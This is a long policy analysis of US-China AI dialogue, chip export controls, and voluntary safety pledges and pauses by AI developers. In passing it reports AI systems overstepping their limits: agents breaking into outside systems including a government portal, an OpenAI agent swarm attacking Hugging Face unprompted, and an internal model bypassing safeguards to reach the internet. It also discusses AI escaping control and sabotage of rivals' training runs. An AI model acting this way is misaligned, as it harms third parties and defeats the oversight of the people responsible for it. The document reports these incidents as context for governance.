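| Beijing, May 2026 | Formal government talks on AI | Their form, settled in September |
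| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | What an incident is and who answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, human involvement in major military action | What "major" and "involvement" mean |

Britain invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park, although some British politicians objected. China and the United States both signed the closing declaration, which did not require either country to change anything. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

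The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments devoted to AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round while Joe Biden was president. The nuclear statement that November was more specific, but it may not have required either country to give anything up, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike.

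Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and a few days later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that after the summit Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, and that the two governments meant different things by the "strategic stability" both claimed.

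Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who run the trade negotiations, set up the AI dialogue in September, in the days before and during Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts side by side. They nearly match, except that the Americans use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese keep "AI". In both texts, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry counts the September meeting as the first session. Being part of the trade negotiations gives the dialogue senior attention, but the next dispute over tariffs could disrupt it. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

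Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The deterrence model predicts that a rival will read a conciliatory move this way. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave nearly the opposite explanation, that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident of being ahead. Whichever explanation is right, the Chinese commentary suggests that the invitation did not reassure everyone who received it.

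*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument does not depend on the talks reassuring either side, so it gives even a suspicious government a good reason to attend. But China has the same reason, so both governments may say as little as possible.

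### Undefined incidents and unwritten promises

The case for an incident channel became easier to make in 2026, when AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into outside systems without authorisation, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if such an agent got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A message through a known channel would at least arrive before the affected government had decided whether the intrusion was deliberate. Because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, the message would be more credible if it included technical records that the other side could check.

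Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that what notice each would give the other was also unclear. Specialists who spoke to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning, but it would also require each government to disclose more of its companies' embarrassing failures.

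Triolo pointed out that before the United States and China can use a channel to tell each other about serious AI incidents, each needs rules that make its own AI companies report them. Otherwise, a company could lose control of an agent and neither government might know. RAND found some reporting rules of this kind in China in 2025.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is even vaguer. Bessent announced it on television the next day and, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gave two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an operation. The Czech report *O životě a smrti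 nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, raised the same problem by asking whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a phrase that does not mention weapons. The Chinese government may have agreed to more than it published. But if it later fields an autonomous weapon, it will not have broken any public promise, and the Americans will find it hard to complain.

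Military officers may have made more practical progress. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defence officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and a second group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow because American officials disagreed about it.

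The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri wanted them to go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

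### Chips for sale and chips withheld

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China in October 2022. It has tightened the rules several times since, but has also loosened some controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a tier below Nvidia's best chips, and the American government would take a quarter of the revenue from the sales.

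Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips. In November 2026, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, but he gave no number. The weak demand is a setback for anyone hoping to use such sales as leverage. Miller's work on reactors suggested that a recipient that depends on its supplier has a reason to behave. But a government that fears its supplier will avoid depending on it, and American chip policy had changed often enough to justify that fear. The terms of the sale also required no restraint from China, so the weak demand is little evidence of what China might give up for chips it wanted more.

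Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. The American rules covered shipping a chip to China, but the Commerce Department had earlier advised that they did not cover supplying computing power as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia, for example. The department closed most of this gap with the rule it filed on 16 November 2026.

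Under the interim final rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H200s. Linked sites count together towards the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because American officials think chips sent there are likely to be diverted.

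The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury, so he directed the new restrictions on China while also leading the American side of the AI dialogue with it. He sees no contradiction, and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese officials may find it harder to separate the dialogue from the restrictions. Before the summit, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. At the end of the month, Beijing announced its own export controls on certain robots and their parts, effective 29 December.

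### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

They probably did both. The best evidence that they slowed China is its shortage of AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia had sold 1.3 million of its main chip to just four American cloud companies in 2024. Kessler was defending his own policy, but Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had the opposite interest and also described a shortage. He said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on chips and had never been money.

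Rising Chinese spending on chip-making machines and Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market are evidence that the chip controls spurred China's own chip programme. Chinese purchases of the machines rose 75%, from $28.3 billion in 2022 to $49.6 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that October he put it at zero. Huang wanted the controls lifted, so he had reason to stress the damage. Some of the machine purchases were stockpiling ahead of further bans, and China had set up its national chip fund in 2014, long before the controls. The controls therefore sped up a programme that China already had and gave Chinese customers a reason to buy domestic chips.

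The gap between finished models is smaller than the chip figures would suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek reported training one of its best-known models on only 2,048 chips, a type Nvidia had slowed down to meet the American rules. Chinese engineers may have learned to use chips more efficiently because they had fewer of them. They could also learn from American models and publications, which reduces the number of chips a follower needs.

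The balance between the two effects depends on timing. Suppose, for illustration, that China's computing power would have doubled every year without controls, and that the controls halved it at once but then made it grow 2.5-fold each year. After about three years, China would have as much computing power as it would have had without the controls, and after that it would have more. On these assumptions, someone should favour the controls if they expect the decisive advances within three years, but not if they expect them in ten. Nobody has measured the real growth rates well enough to settle the question. Bessent's judgement that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" implies a delay longer than three years, though he gave no figures.

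### Include China, outrun it or deter it

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, has argued for including China, partly through his own work with Chinese scientists. Since October 2023, he and other Western scientists have met Chinese colleagues, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on ways for states to verify one another's claims about safety. They argue for cooperation because an AI that escapes control would threaten the country that built it as well as its rival. If that is right, China does not need goodwill towards America to cooperate, as long as it understands the risk.

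The dialogues show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a text. It is uncertain whether their governments will follow, as it was with the weapons laboratories and the Chinese diplomats that Johnston studied. Still, by agreeing on a list of dangers, the scientists have partly defined what would count as an incident.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, questioned whether there was a race at all. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence of Chinese leaders pursuing superintelligence as a contest for supremacy, and that American talk of such a contest could create one by making caution look like surrender, a process the spiral model also describes. Chinese policy gives him some support. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy but none for building the most powerful system. But DeepSeek says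 that general AI is its goal, and a government can change its aims once it sees what a technology can do. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. His point weakens Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument more for 2026 than for 2025, because talk of a race can lead to a real one over time.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies gain a lead in AI before bargaining with their adversaries. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, deny chips and chip-making equipment to adversaries, and use its lead to gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to a growing circle of countries in return for their support, until the remaining adversaries preferred accepting the same terms to competing.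 He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace. His company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the controls, though this doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

The strategy's strength is that it does not require trusting the Chinese government. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* also supports it up to a point, since a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But safety in that model depends on the lead divided by the laggard's enmity, and chip controls may raise both. If controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but double China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 62.5%. The bargain at the end has the same weakness that Stafford and Trager found in payments, because the Chinese government would have to believe that a coalition with overwhelming power would still keep its promises.

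*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. It could corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb a data centre. If each side knows this, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance, even though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect the two sides to trust each other or either to keep a lasting lead. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and also propose controls to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists. The approach is attractive because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, so the threat already exists and needs no treaty.

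Deterrence of this kind requires each side to see how far the other has progressed, and to agree at least roughly on what would provoke an attack. A country might miss a new method that needed few extra chips, or mistake an ordinary training run for the decisive one, or a runaway agent for sabotage. An incident channel is therefore more useful between countries that threaten each other than between friendly ones, and Hendrycks and his co-authors have as much reason as Bengio to want it to work. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems less confident than before that the rival is the main danger. In an essay of 22 November 2026, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people.

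### Sharing the benefits or stopping together

Some proposals would give a rival a share of AI's benefits in return for restraint, but would not share the coalition's military lead. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that member states regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and stop other countries from undercutting them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious precedent, but most of its members had no nuclear weapons programme to give up, while China already has one of the two leading AI industries. Access to American models would tempt countries that could not build their own, but China also offers such countries AI partnerships and signed up 28 of them in July 2026, according to Asia Times.

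A verified halt would require both sides to give up the same thing. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's slightly older H100 chips would have to move it to a site that inspectors could monitor.

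The two numbers are consistent, because sixteen H100s would need about two years at full rated speed to carry out 10²⁴ operations, and nearer five in practice. Anyone cheating with a cluster below the limit would therefore progress slowly. The American rule of November 2026 has a different purpose and a far looser threshold. With 750 H100s, a Chinese company could reach 10²⁴ operations in about sixteen days at full speed, or in under six weeks at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

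Equal limits would avoid the complaint Japan had about its naval ratio. They would also avoid the weakness of both Amodei's bargain and Stafford and Trager's, which is that China would remain permanently second. But a halt would require inspectors in the data centres that each economy increasingly depends on, which is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Better methods also let developers do more with the same number of operations, so the treaty would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

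Neither government is close to this. Chan called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, although he also said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party had just won control of Congress, but some of its members also want stricter chip controls, so the new majority could push to restrain AI development at home while denying chips to China.

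### Have the talks changed the pace?

There is no good evidence that the talks have slowed the AI race on either side. None of the agreements limits computing power or the training or release of models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, said after Shenzhen that the summit would not alter America's choice to compete. McGuire thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

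The two governments wanted to avoid misunderstandings, not to slow down, so it would be unfair to count the dialogue as a failure. An incident channel could make a war less likely even if both sides build as fast as before. The dialogue is also only months old. Argentina and Brazil took eleven years to get from their first nuclear agreement to a joint inspection agency, even though neither was in a hurry to build anything.

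If talks changed the pace of AI development, the first signs should be in the size of the largest training runs and the number of chips each country installs. Satellites and power companies can observe the buildings and electricity that chips need, and investment plans show intentions a year or more ahead. The time between finishing a model and releasing it would also be informative, particularly if Bessent's exchange on testing produces results. Scores on tests of ability are a poorer guide because they can keep rising for months after a company has cut back.

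A slowdown could have causes other than the talks. Export controls would slow China but not American companies. An accident would probably slow the company that had it, and a shortage of money or electricity would slow whichever country ran short. Restraint that came from the talks should appear in both countries at about the same time, soon after an agreement, and among companies that had not had an accident. It should also continue when one side has a chance to pull ahead.

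A useful record for judging the incident channel would list serious cross-border incidents, when each government learned of them, and from whom. Most of that list would be secret. But companies and victims have already made several such break-ins public, and when the next one affects both countries, it will be easy to check whether the victim's government learned of it from the other government or on its own.

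## Shared rules among competing AI developers

Private companies train the most capable AI models, so they could slow the race themselves, whatever the US and Chinese governments agree. Since 2023 they have made a series of safety promises, mostly about how carefully they build models and hardly ever about how fast.

### Who promised what

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on safety research, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about threats, flaws in their models and worrying new abilities.

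The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further and included a Chinese company, Beijing-based Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Sixteen developers signed them at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Each promised to define in advance which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Of all these promises, this one comes closest to limiting the pace of development, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has reached it.

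In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, used a Chinese industry alliance to make much the same promises as American developers. The two sides had mostly made their promises in separate groups, so neither had to explain to the other if it broke them.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies do not share an auditor or a testing method, though they will meet regularly to set standards. The accord does not limit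 how fast a company can build if it passes its own audit.

| Commitment | Who is inside | Who is outside | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Six American companies | Every Chinese developer | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Zhipu | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Only above thresholds each company sets |
| Chinese industry, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Every American developer | None |
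| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Every Chinese developer, Microsoft, Amazon | None |

### How well they kept their word

The most direct study of compliance covers an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on this measure, and 11 scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean weak security.

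By late 2025, twelve companies had published the safety frameworks that the Seoul commitments required. Zhipu was not among them. Lily Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria to compare the twelve frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries, and scored them between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best feature of every existing framework would have scored 52%. These scores measure the quality of the written plans, not whether companies follow them.

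The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023 and grades strictly, assessed eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Zhipu, Meta and xAI, which had all signed the Seoul commitments, each got a D, as did DeepSeek, which had not signed. The grades cover much more than the Seoul commitments, but they provide no evidence that signing made careless companies safer.

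Competition also affected when companies kept their promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing any safety document for it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment.

There is better evidence that developers imitate each other's precautions. Anthropic published a policy tying safeguards to its models' abilities in September 2023, OpenAI published one three months later, and Google followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies, so imitation is only part of the explanation. In 2025 Anthropic and then OpenAI added stricter protections against biological misuse because they could no longer rule out that their models would help with it. Both companies still released the models, with the new protections.

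Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this imitation works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The evidence is his own recollection, but the mechanism is believable for a practice such as publishing risk reports. It seems less likely to work for a long delay, since many researchers choose an employer for the chance to work on the newest models.

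### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards on their models, ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse.

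The exchange of safety tests between Anthropic and OpenAI continued despite a commercial dispute. Anthropic had just cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing its staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The exchange carried little risk because customers were already using all the models tested, but this also meant the tests could not delay their release. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which the tests did not cover. The tests probably helped each company find problems it had missed, which is useful even if neither slows development.

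### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence could become a race with no time for precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to success first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

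Two competitors that merge have no reason to cut corners to beat each other, so this promise could reduce the danger more than anything in the table above. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was close enough and safe enough, and it would not have to consider the question if it believed it was ahead. OpenAI has never announced that any rival met the conditions.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) compared the charter with new principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 and concluded that the company would no longer step aside. But the clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website on 24 June. OpenAI seems to be moving to a different idea, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described in a blog post that April. He compared artificial general intelligence to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology so broadly that nobody has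 the ring. A competitor would be unwise to rely on OpenAI's help.

### Pausing only when ahead

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

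The reasoning matches the race model, in which a larger lead lets a developer take more precautions. The new policy is probably also more honest, since a promise that a company would break under pressure reassures nobody. But if several developers are equally advanced and each will pause only when it is well ahead, none of them pauses, even if all would prefer to slow down together. A developer rarely knows how far ahead it is, because its rivals keep their newest models private, and it will be tempted to underestimate its lead when a pause would be expensive.

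### The calls to slow down together

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical or political means to slow everyone down. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those means, but does not ask any company to slow down in the meantime.

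John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, such common knowledge can help only if most developers would rather slow down and are stopped mainly by doubts about each other.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz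 (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This is the clearest case so far of one leading developer accepting a rule because another had. Evaluators from groups such as the research organisation METR would work inside the company with an employee's access and report whether it kept its commitments. By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They could supply the verification that the earlier promises lacked and that any agreement on pace would need, but until such an agreement exists, they have no limit on pace to enforce.

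Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race for market share invites the worst outcomes, but noted that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company, Anthropic, was winning that race. Karpf argued that the industry should not police itself. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post from June, had responded to Anthropic's wish for an option to pause by pointing out that a company with billions of dollars coming in would keep earning them during a pause. These arguments show that a leader's call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of its intentions, though not that slowing down is a bad idea. A leader that only wanted to protect its position might make the same call, so a delay that a leader imposes on itself alone is better evidence.

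### Pauses after incidents and pauses by choice

OpenAI paused in September 2026 after an incident of its own. An internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models to work on security. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause had really hurt the company's competitive position and that they had decided on it without knowing what standards their rivals were following. A developer can evidently stop by itself when it is alarmed enough. But OpenAI would have had good reason to stop even if no other company had promised anything, so the pause is weak evidence about shared norms.

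Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on the same day, Anthropic announced it was postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. The company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

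The delay has limits. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, which will recover part of the lost time. Anthropic had also released two new models earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, so its customers already had recent products. However, it has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if security progress is too slow. Moving that many people is stronger evidence of sincerity than the date alone, because those engineers will not be improving the next model in the meantime.

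Anthropic delayed without waiting for a competitor to agree. OpenAI published its proposals a few hours later, but neither Business Standard nor UA.News reports a matching delay. No leading developer is yet known to have paused because a competitor had agreed to pause too.

### Competition law

An agreement among AI developers to hold back new models might be illegal, because American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

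Companies have also misused this kind of cooperation. In the 1950s American carmakers set up a joint programme to develop pollution controls and share the patents. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using it to avoid competing over the controls and to delay installing them, and the companies settled. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

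The carmakers' case is a good argument against a broad exemption, but a weaker one against letting companies share incident reports or agree on common tests, since officials could watch for abuse and the companies would not be setting release dates together. Companies can also make separate public pledges, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on evaluators, although a pledge that openly depends on a rival's behaviour starts to resemble an agreement.

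A law that applied to every developer would avoid the problem. Amodei now wants one, including a limit on using new models to build their successors. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation has largely stalled but that this could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Some of them want stricter rules than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

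### Outsiders and copying

A developer outside an agreement can gain ground while the others delay. If Chinese models still trail the American frontier by about seven months, a six-week delay by every American company would cut the lead by about a fifth, assuming the Chinese companies kept their pace. American companies that stayed out would gain sooner because they are closer behind. Investors add to the pressure against delaying. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit among the obstacles, together with Trump's opposition and competition at home and abroad. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delay. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed by a six-week delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

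American accusations of copying make it harder to bring Chinese developers into shared rules. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because the American companies hold the account records. Even if some details are wrong, a company that believes a competitor is copying its models will hesitate to give that competitor the kind of access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025.

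The accusations of copying also weaken a common argument against an American slowdown, which is that Chinese developers would pull ahead. If they owe much of their progress to American models, a slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. They could still catch up with existing models, but they would find it harder to surpass them.

### Has any shared rule slowed a developer?

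There is no good evidence that a shared rule has made an AI developer hold back a model. A convincing case would need a company that was ready and eager to train or release a model, a shared rule that required it to wait, and some sign that it would have gone ahead if its rivals had not accepted the rule too. The Seoul commitments should have produced such cases if companies' own thresholds were strict, but no signatory appears to have held back a model and cited its Seoul commitment as the reason. A company might have held one back quietly, since few announce products they decide not to build.

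The norms have probably made some developers more careful. These developers publish more about risks than they did in 2023, and at least two have accepted the idea of outsiders working inside their companies. These steps take money and staff, so they may slow development slightly, but no outsider has measured the effect.

Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a developer might accept if its rivals were bound too. Acting alone, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei has suggested a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. Part of the difference may be caution about an untested rule, since Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment. But if Anthropic wanted only the shorter wait, it would have little reason to propose a longer one that would bind itself as well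 as its competitors.
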